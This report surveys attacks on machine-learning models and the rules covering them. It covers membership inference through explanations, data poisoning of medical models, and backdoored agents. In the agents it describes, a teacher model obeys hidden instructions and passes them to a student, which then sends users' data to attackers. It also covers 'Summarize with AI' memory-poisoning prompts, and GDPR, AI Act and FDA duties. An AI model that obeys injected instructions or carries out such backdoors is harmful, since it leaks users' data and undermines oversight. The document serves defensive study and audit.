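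The same membership inference attack reveals more when a model is trained only on people who share a sensitive trait. Suppose 5% of adults have defaulted on a loan, as have 6% of a lender's borrowers. If the lender trains a model on all its borrowers, learning that someone is in the training data raises the probability that they have defaulted from 5% to 6%. If it trains the model only on defaulters, the probability rises to 100%, or to about 81% if the attack has a precision of 80%.

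Membership inference was a problem in genetics before companies sold machine learning as a service. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) cites a 2008 membership attack by Homer and colleagues on pooled genetic data from the US National Institutes of Health and other organisations. Genetic studies often recruit people with one particular disease, so finding out that someone took part can reveal their diagnosis.

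Specialised datasets also tend to be small. Knolle and colleagues' audit suggests that a hospital that trains a large model on data from few patients will expose more of them.

### More queries and more explanations

Anybody who applies to an online loan service can query its model, while only a few dozen doctors can query a diagnostic tool inside a hospital. Each loan applicant may get only one decision. That can be enough for a membership inference attack, but the attacker would have to apply in somebody else's name, which is riskier than querying a public chatbot.

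People who are refused a loan or treatment often want to know why, and an explanation is a further output that can leak. One common kind lists how much the model's confidence p would change with each field of the record:

eᵢ = ∂p/∂xᵢ

For logistic regression, this works out as

eᵢ = p · (1 − p) · wᵢ

where wᵢ is the model's weight for field i. The factor p · (1 − p) is 0.09 when the confidence is 0.90 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. Every number in the explanation is therefore about nine times smaller for the applicant the model is surer about. Models tend to be surer about members, so small numbers are evidence of membership, even if the lender hides the confidence score. In this simple model, the lender could stop the leak by giving only the relative importance of each field, which is the same for every applicant. In a deep network, the relative importance varies too.

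Shokri and colleagues' attack measures the spread of the numbers in an explanation,

variance = Σ (eᵢ − ē)²

where ē is their average, and calls the record a member if the variance is below a cut-off. In the loan example, the variance is about 83 times smaller at a confidence of 0.99 than at 0.90. They ran the attack 100 times on each of six datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Did explanations reveal membership? |
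|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 97% | 29% | No |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 93% | 53% | No |
| Readmission of diabetic patients | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census data on income | 85% | 85% | No |

On the last two datasets, no attack beat guessing, not even those that used the loss, probably because the models hardly overfitted. The photograph models overfitted badly, but their explanations varied so much between images that a single cut-off did not work.

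The number of fields also matters. In tests on artificial data, Shokri and colleagues found almost no connection between explanations and membership when records had up to about 100 fields, but a clear one when they had between 1,000 and 10,000. The Texas hospital records had 6,170 fields. Explanations for a short loan form may therefore leak less than those for a long medical record.

Explanations did not help an attacker who already had the model's loss. The danger is greatest when a system hides its scores for safety but releases detailed explanations of its decisions.

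Some explanations leak training data more directly. One method explains a decision by showing the training records that influenced it most, so a lender using it would show applicants other people's files. When the model was queried with a training record, the explanation often included that same record, which revealed that it was in the training set. With enough queries, Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost the whole training set when the records had many fields. Members of minorities were at high risk because unusual records have more influence on the model.

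A counterfactual explanation shows an applicant what would have changed the outcome, such as an extra $3,000 of income. If this is the smallest sufficient change, it reveals the distance to the decision boundary, which a label-only attack may otherwise need thousands of queries to estimate.

Later researchers extended the attacks beyond membership inference. *DeepLeak* (2026) cites work that reconstructed faces from explanations and other work that inferred people's race and gender. Another attack recovered private inputs from Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the fields that contributed to it. This attack worked on leading commercial services.

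Some explanation methods are safer. SmoothGrad averages the explanation over many slightly noisy copies of the record, and none of Shokri and colleagues' attacks on it did better than guessing. But the noisy copies can be unlike any real record, so the explanation may describe the model's actual decision less faithfully. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs an accurate explanation, but accurate explanations leak more.

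### More suppliers

Few organisations build every part of a system themselves. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters), software packages, prompt templates and training datasets among the parts an attacker can reach through a supplier. A tampered collection of prompt templates can pass hidden instructions to every agent that uses it.

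If each of n suppliers independently has a chance c of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

If each supplier has a 1% chance of failing in a given year and failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is about 3% with three suppliers and 18% with twenty. Real suppliers often depend on the same few packages and base models, so their failures are not independent. Shared parts make it less likely that at least one supplier fails in a given year, but a single failure can then reach many customers at once.

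### Decisions that return as training data

An insurer might retrain its model every year on the claims it has settled. If the insurer paid a fraudulent claim, that claim then enters the training data labeled "valid", even though the attacker never had access to that data.

This route is weaker than it looks because the model learns little from a claim it already approves, just as a stamped X-ray adds little to training if it was already labelled "healthy". The model would learn most from claims that it scored as doubtful but a deceived employee approved.

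Agents that improve themselves rewrite their own tools and keep the changes that raise their score on a benchmark, so an attacker can try to corrupt them through the benchmark. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) tested this attack, with mixed results. One benchmark, meant to make agents write code with a hidden entry point, failed completely on one of three platforms. One agent built a tool that always added the entry point, but never used it in the test tasks. A benchmark for loading settings files was more successful. The agents learned to load the files in unsafe ways, even in new tasks where the safe way would have been enough.

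### Medicine

Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, put false medical information into a popular training dataset for language models. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the misinformation made up only 0.001% of the data. That share is small but not unusually so, since it is about six times the share of the 250 documents in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%, but the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks.

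This was poisoning without a trigger, so it was not a backdoor, and that affects the expected harm. An attacker with a trigger chooses when the model fails, and q stays small. Without a trigger, anybody who asks about the topic can get the false answer, but a tester can also find it. The tester would have to ask about the affected topics, because a good score on the usual medical benchmarks did not show that a model was free of poisoning.

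Alber and colleagues also built a filter that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful, so a hospital would have to deal with about one false alarm for every four correct ones. Because the filter relies on established relationships, it may also wrongly flag an answer based on a new finding.

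Attackers can also poison a medical model during fine-tuning. In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* (2024), adding more poisoned examples raised the attack success rate on every task in all four models tested. Advice against vaccination was the easiest behaviour to produce. The Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters were about equally vulnerable, while the GPT models were more resistant.

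### Credit, insurance and face recognition

The evidence for these fields is less direct. Shokri and colleagues came closest to a credit application with census data on income, and no attack on that data beat guessing. *TabPATE* reports a near-perfect attack on German credit records, but it relied on mislabelled copies in a model's prompt. The two tests differ so much that a bank can't use either to judge how exposed its own model is.

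Nwadike and colleagues' backdoor attack on an X-ray model is relevant to insurance because a false diagnosis can support a claim, but they did not measure how many false diagnoses would lead to a wrong payment.

Researchers have tested face recognition far more thoroughly, mainly with inversion attacks. The harm may also last longer than in other fields, since a face, unlike a stolen password, can't be replaced. A picture that a classifier recognises may still fail a real identity check, which may also test whether a live person is in front of the camera. None of these studies attacked the working system of a lender, insurer or border agency.

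### Software agents

A model that gives advice does harm only if someone acts on its mistakes, but an agent acts by itself. An agent also reads web pages, files and messages from strangers, any of which can contain a backdoor trigger.

Developers often fine-tune agents on traces, records of what an agent saw and what it did next. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) tested three ways to plant a backdoor in an agent. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent send a user's private information to the attacker's server whenever a trigger appeared. The tests used the benchmarks τ-Bench, where agents serve customers with software tools, and WebArena, where agents use websites.

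| Point of entry | Attack success rate, customer service | Attack success rate, websites |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned traces in the fine-tuning data | 97.1% with 100 poisoned examples | 99.1% with 454 poisoned examples |
| Backdoored base model, later fine-tuned on clean data | Above 90% | 100% |
| Poisoned environment during data collection | 100% with 200 poisoned examples | 91.7% with 1,242 poisoned examples |

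In the customer-service test, the poisoned traces were added to about 4,000 clean ones. The attack success rate was zero with 40 poisoned traces, 1% with 80 and 97% with 100.

The poisoned environment is the newest of these routes, and it needs no access to the developer's data. It works as follows:

1. The attacker hides an instruction in a web page or in the output of a tool.
2. The developer sends a strong "teacher" model out to collect traces. It reads the instruction and obeys.
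3. The developer's filters judge the trace to be good and keep it.
4. The developer trains a cheaper "student" model on the traces, and it learns to obey the same instruction.

Because the trigger is the instruction itself, this could be ordinary prompt injection, in which an attacker's text makes a model misbehave. To check, Boisvert and colleagues gave the student the instruction before the poisoned training. The student followed it 17% of the time in customer service and 41% on websites. The poisoned training therefore accounted for most of the effect in customer service and about half of the final rate on websites.

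Fine-tuning on the poisoned data raised the share of customer-service tasks that the agent completed from 23% to 44%, so a developer who tracked only that number would have thought the data was good.

Defences mostly did poorly. The best filter caught 69% of the poisoned website traces with no false alarms. Boisvert and colleagues argue that the remaining traces, fewer than 400, would still be enough, because 225 poisoned examples had some effect in their test of direct poisoning. Training an agent on the filtered data would be stronger evidence, since "some effect" may mean a very low success rate. GPT-5 mini, used as a judge of the agent's actions, caught every attack on websites with no false alarms. In customer service, it caught none and flagged 89% of harmless cases. Sending a customer's details to another server can be part of the job there, so judging an action requires the context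 of the whole task.

The agents were weak by current standards. Most had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the one in the poisoned-environment test completed about 16% of its website tasks. However, a model with 32 billion parameters was as vulnerable in customer service as one with 7 billion.

In November 2026, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft described how poisoned datasets and checkpoints, the first two routes in the table, can compromise coding agents after pretraining. The result can be worse than a leak, because coding agents can run commands and a backdoor can make one execute an attacker's program on the user's computer.

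*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of trigger matters for such agents. The 92.7% success rate over 32 attempts in its pretraining experiment was for a file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could occur naturally on one company's computers, so the attacker would not have to deliver it. The rate was only 10.5% for a rare string of symbols, which an attacker must plant in something the agent reads.

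Many of the poisoned documents were ordinary technical notes stating that a certain path should lead to a certain command, and these usually worked better than documents imitating an agent's conversations. All the models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the larger ones did not see more poison, but the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% with 600 million parameters to 92.7% with 4 billion. This is better evidence that size itself increases the danger than a comparison of models trained on different amounts of text.

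What a backdoored agent can do depends on its permissions. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Microsoft's advice to give agents only the permissions they need, run their code in isolation, restrict their network traffic and have a person approve high-impact actions. These measures reduce the loss from each error and the share of errors that nobody catches, but they don't remove the backdoor.

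### Attacks outside the laboratory

Confirmed cases are scarce. Semgrep knew of no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model, and Pogorelec reports that Microsoft had not seen attackers use the Lazarus method for editing dormant neurons.

The closest real case changes an assistant's memory rather than its training. Microsoft found companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. A person who clicks one may get a useful summary, but the assistant also stores an instruction that can influence its recommendations weeks later. TechNadu's *Poisoning of AI Buttons for Recommendations Rise as Attackers Hide Instructions* reports more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The instruction stays hidden until the user asks a relevant question, as a backdoor does until it is triggered, but it affects only that user's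 assistant, and deleting it should undo the effect.

Other recent attacks on AI systems used ordinary malicious software. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026, two releases of Microsoft's agent-framework package stole login credentials for cloud and code-hosting services as soon as Python started. In June, according to the security company StepSecurity, an attacker used a compromised account to add files to a Microsoft code repository. The files ran the attacker's code when a developer opened the folder in an AI coding tool. Within hours, GitHub had disabled 73 Microsoft repositories. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) reports that attackers who broke in through LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to language models, collected credentials and mined cryptocurrency.

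For most attackers, ordinary methods such as theft and forgery are easier than attacking the model. A thief who copies a hospital's database gets names and diagnoses for every patient, while a membership inference attack gives an uncertain yes or no about one person whose record the attacker already has. Hundreds of large health data breaches have been recorded in the United States, which suggests that stealing records is not especially hard. Stolen credentials work at once, and a dishonest claimant can forge a receipt. A backdoor is slower because the poisoned data has to get past the developer's filters, somebody has to deploy the model, and the trigger has to reach it.

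The shortage of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because these attacks are hard to notice. A single-query membership attack looks like a normal request in the system's logs, and a good backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses it. Attackers may also be unable to steal the data directly. If a hospital publishes a model but keeps its patient records on a computer with no network connection, an outsider can attack only the model.

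An ordinary break-in can also be the first stage of a backdoor attack. Microsoft warns that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could give an attacker the access needed to edit a model's parameters. The credentials stolen through the agent-framework package could open such systems. Changing the passwords keeps the thief out but doesn't undo edits to the parameters. Microsoft therefore advises companies to compare every checkpoint with the original model before deployment and after each update. Lazarus-type edits make large changes in a few places, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes parameters broadly.

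## What do law and regulators require?

Microsoft's advice to compare checkpoints is voluntary. Developers also have legal duties, but in Europe those already in force mostly concern privacy, and they depend on whether a trained model is itself personal data.

Suppose the hospital sends its pneumonia model to a clinic in another country, as a file that contains the model's parameters but no X-rays. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If the file contains personal data, the clinic needs a legal basis for holding data about patients it has never treated. If the file doesn't, the GDPR applies to the X-rays that the clinic feeds into the model but not to the model itself.

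### Can parameters be personal data?

Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards argued in *Algorithms that remember* (2018) that trained models can count as personal data. Lawyers had traditionally seen a model as its owner's intellectual property. That view assumes that nobody can recover information about the training data from the model, but membership inference and model inversion sometimes make this possible.

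They argue by comparison with pseudonymised data, such as patient files with codes in place of names. The GDPR still treats these files as personal data, because someone with extra information can link them back to people. A model's parameters don't identify anybody on their own either. But an attacker who knows a few facts about a patient can combine them with the model to recover another fact, or to learn that the patient was in the training data. If people are reasonably likely to have the means to do this, the model resembles the coded files. Patients would then have rights over the model, including a right to erasure, which might force the hospital to retrain it.

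Hamburg's data protection authority took the opposite view of language models in a discussion paper of July 2024. It argued that such a model stores fragments of words and the statistical links between them, rather than information about identifiable people. On this view, people have rights over a model's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself. This is hard to reconcile with a model that can reproduce nearly all of a novel from its opening. Parameters can store text without containing a readable sentence, as a compressed file does.

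### The European standard

The Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The board replied in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that such a model is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case. A model built to give out personal data from its training, such as one fine-tuned to mimic somebody's voice, can never count as anonymous.

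For any other model, and for every person in its training data, the likelihood of extracting that person's data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, on purpose or by accident. In webinar slides, the EDPB (2025) used the phrase "very unlikely".

Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost and time of an attack, the extra information an attacker could get, and technological developments. A model that only employees can use may need less testing than a public one. The hospital's model would need a stricter test once the clinic has the file, because the file gives the clinic white-box access.

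The EDPB lists attacks that a developer might be expected to test:

- membership inference and attribute inference
- exfiltration, or getting data out of the model
- regurgitation, where a generative model repeats its training data
- model inversion
- reconstruction of training data

The list of attacks is neither compulsory nor complete, and every attack on it except membership inference would count as model inversion in the broad sense. Developers should also document who ran the tests, how, and with what results. They should record the ratio of training data to parameters too, which fits the evidence that leakage depends on a model's capacity relative to its data. If the authority finds the documents unconvincing, it can find that the developer has breached the GDPR's duty of accountability.

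This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who can meet it much more easily than an outsider can. A developer can retrain a model of modest size without a disputed record, which the accuser described by Zhang and colleagues could not do. Membership inference is therefore more useful to a regulator than to a claimant in court.

The standard covers only people whose data went into the model, so it is largely consistent with McSherry's point about general patterns. A warfarin model that reveals everyone's gene equally well, whether or not their data went into it, could still count as anonymous. But the GDPR applies when an insurer uses the model on a named patient, because the insurer is then processing that patient's data.

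If a developer trained a model on unlawfully collected data and then made it truly anonymous, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considers that the earlier breach should not affect later use of the model. If the model is not anonymous, another company that wants to deploy it should first check that the developer made it lawfully.

### How small is "insignificant"?

The EDPB's opinion on AI models sets no numerical threshold. *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment*, a commentary, criticizes the opinion for being full of qualifications and for leaving so much to national authorities that they may apply it differently. It also objects that the methods for showing anonymity are still being actively researched.

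The second objection is more serious. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of 100,000 patients, attacks the records of 1,000 of them chosen at random, and recovers nothing. If 0.3% of all the records were extractable, a sample of that size would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. The clean result is therefore compatible with about 300 exposed patients, and the standard applies to each of them. The hospital could attack every record instead, as Knolle and colleagues did, but they trained 200 models for each dataset, which nobody can do for a large language model.

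Differential privacy, which the EDPB singles out among the methods a developer can use in training, gives a limit for every patient without any attack. Leaving out δ,

odds of membership after seeing the model ≤ e^ε · odds before

If an attacker initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a patient was in the training data, ε = 1 keeps that estimate below 2.7%, while ε = 8 allows it to reach about 97%. Only the first figure looks insignificant, but no authority has set a threshold between them.

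The July 2025 recommendations of CNIL, France's data protection authority, include putting robust filters in the system around a model so that its use doesn't involve personal data (CNIL, 2025). Filters may help when people can reach the model only through that system, but not once somebody has the parameters. The EDPB wants authorities to consider direct access to the model too.

### PANAME, a regulator's audit library

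CNIL also led the development of PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models), a software library meant to make the tests easier to run. CNIL's announcement of the project, *PANAME* (2025), lists three obstacles for companies that the library is meant to remove: a scattered research literature, experimental code that takes a lot of work to adapt, and no common framework for the tests. CNIL supplied the legal framework, and PEReN, a government unit that specialises in digital platforms, did most of the programming. The cybersecurity agency ANSSI and a research project led by the institute Inria contributed expertise.

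The library runs membership inference, attribute inference and data reconstruction, with black-box or white-box access. It does not look for backdoors. As Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME* describes, an audit has five steps:

1. Connect the library to the model. It accepts chatbot interfaces in OpenAI's style, language models in the GGUF file format, and some classifiers.
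2. Set up the data for the test.
3. Run the attacks.
4. Compute measures of risk.
5. Generate a report.

About thirty companies tried the library before its release. CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), the call for volunteers, offered no payment and asked applicants whether they could supply shadow models and, if not, why. A company that can't supply them will get a weaker audit.

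The call also raised a legal complication, because an attack that extracts personal data is itself a use of personal data. An audit that runs such an attack can therefore fall under the same law it is checking compliance with. CNIL treated the trials as scientific research and told participants not to base decisions about individuals on the results.

In an appendix to the call, CNIL distinguishes attribute inference from an ordinary statistical guess about a neighbourhood because the aim of attribute inference is to learn about individuals in the training data. Jayaraman and Evans's results show that this aim is not enough to distinguish the two, so an auditor also has to run the attack on people outside the training data.

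The partners published the first version of PANAME, which is free and open source, on 7 December 2026 (Lausson, 2026, *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*). They plan a scientific challenge and, in early 2027, a workshop. They warn that a test that finds no leak can't rule one out, so a developer can use a PANAME report as evidence that a model is anonymous, but not as proof.

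### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with backdoors more directly. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Where appropriate, they must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack:

- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, which manipulates pretrained components used in training
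- inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks
- attacks on flaws in the model

The Act doesn't define confidentiality attacks, but membership inference and model inversion clearly qualify. The terms "data poisoning" and "model poisoning" cover the best-known ways to plant a backdoor. Neither quite fits the Lazarus method, which edits a finished model, or a backdoor hidden in the network's code. Those would come under a more general duty to resist outsiders who try to alter what a system does. The article is less help against a dishonest provider, such as the company in Goldwasser and colleagues' loan example, which plants the backdoor and also has the duty to prevent it.

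The duty applies only to uses that the Act classifies as high-risk. These include credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but the list does not mention coding agents or the payment of insurance claims. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate security duties.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of changes to the Act. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and access to essential services now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into products already covered by EU safety law has until 2 August 2028. As adopted in 2024, the Act counted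 medical devices among those products, so a hospital's diagnostic model could have the later deadline. Systems already on the market get a grace period.

According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was so that companies would have the technical standards and guidelines before the duties begin. This reason makes sense for Article 15, which doesn't specify how much poisoning a system must withstand or how a provider should test for it.

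### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. The 67-page draft covers a device's whole life, from design to use (Al-Faruque, 2025). It applies to any device with at least one AI-enabled software function and describes what the maker should include in an application to sell it (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Its cybersecurity section lists data poisoning, model inversion and data leakage among the threats for makers to consider.

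The FDA does not appear to have finalized the draft guidance. An agenda on its website in February 2026 put the final version on the "B-list", for guidance that the agency will publish if resources allow. Even final guidance would only make recommendations, but the FDA can still ask a maker about these threats when it reviews a device.

### What the rules demand and what the attacks need

| | Membership inference | Model inversion | Backdoor | Status in December 2026 |
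|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the EDPB reads it | On the list of tests | On the list in several forms | Not part of the anonymity test | In force |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Covered as a confidentiality attack | Covered as a confidentiality attack | Data and model poisoning named | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| FDA draft guidance | Comes closest to data leakage | Named | Data poisoning named | Draft, not binding |

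NIST's taxonomy names all three families, but it creates no duties.

Of the three attacks, model inversion is the best covered. All three texts apply to it, and one of them is already in force. Developers also have a good test for at least one form of it, extraction from language models, but they have no equally reliable test for face reconstruction.

The usual membership inference scores cannot show that a model meets the legal standard, because the EDPB requires an insignificant risk for every individual and the scores are averages. Developers also have a reason to choose a weak attack. On large language models, attacks without reference models do little better than guessing, so a developer could run six of them, report an AUC near 0.5 and call the model anonymous. The EDPB partly addresses this by counting a passed test only as evidence of resistance to the attack tested. An authority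 could also ask the developer to plant some records in the training data and show that the audit finds them. If an attack misses a document the model has seen 32 times, its failure to find a patient's record that appeared once is little evidence that the patient is protected.

A test result can also go out of date as attacks improve. In four years, the best label-only attacks went from needing thousands of queries per record to needing one. A hospital can retest a model it keeps on its own servers and withdraw it if a new attack works, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. A model that was anonymous when it was released may therefore not stay anonymous.

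Article 15 requires providers to detect poisoning where appropriate, but no available test can certify that a model has no backdoor. Providers will probably have to rely on records of where their data and models came from. If a supplier hides a backdoor from an honest provider, however, the provider's records will look the same as those for a clean model.
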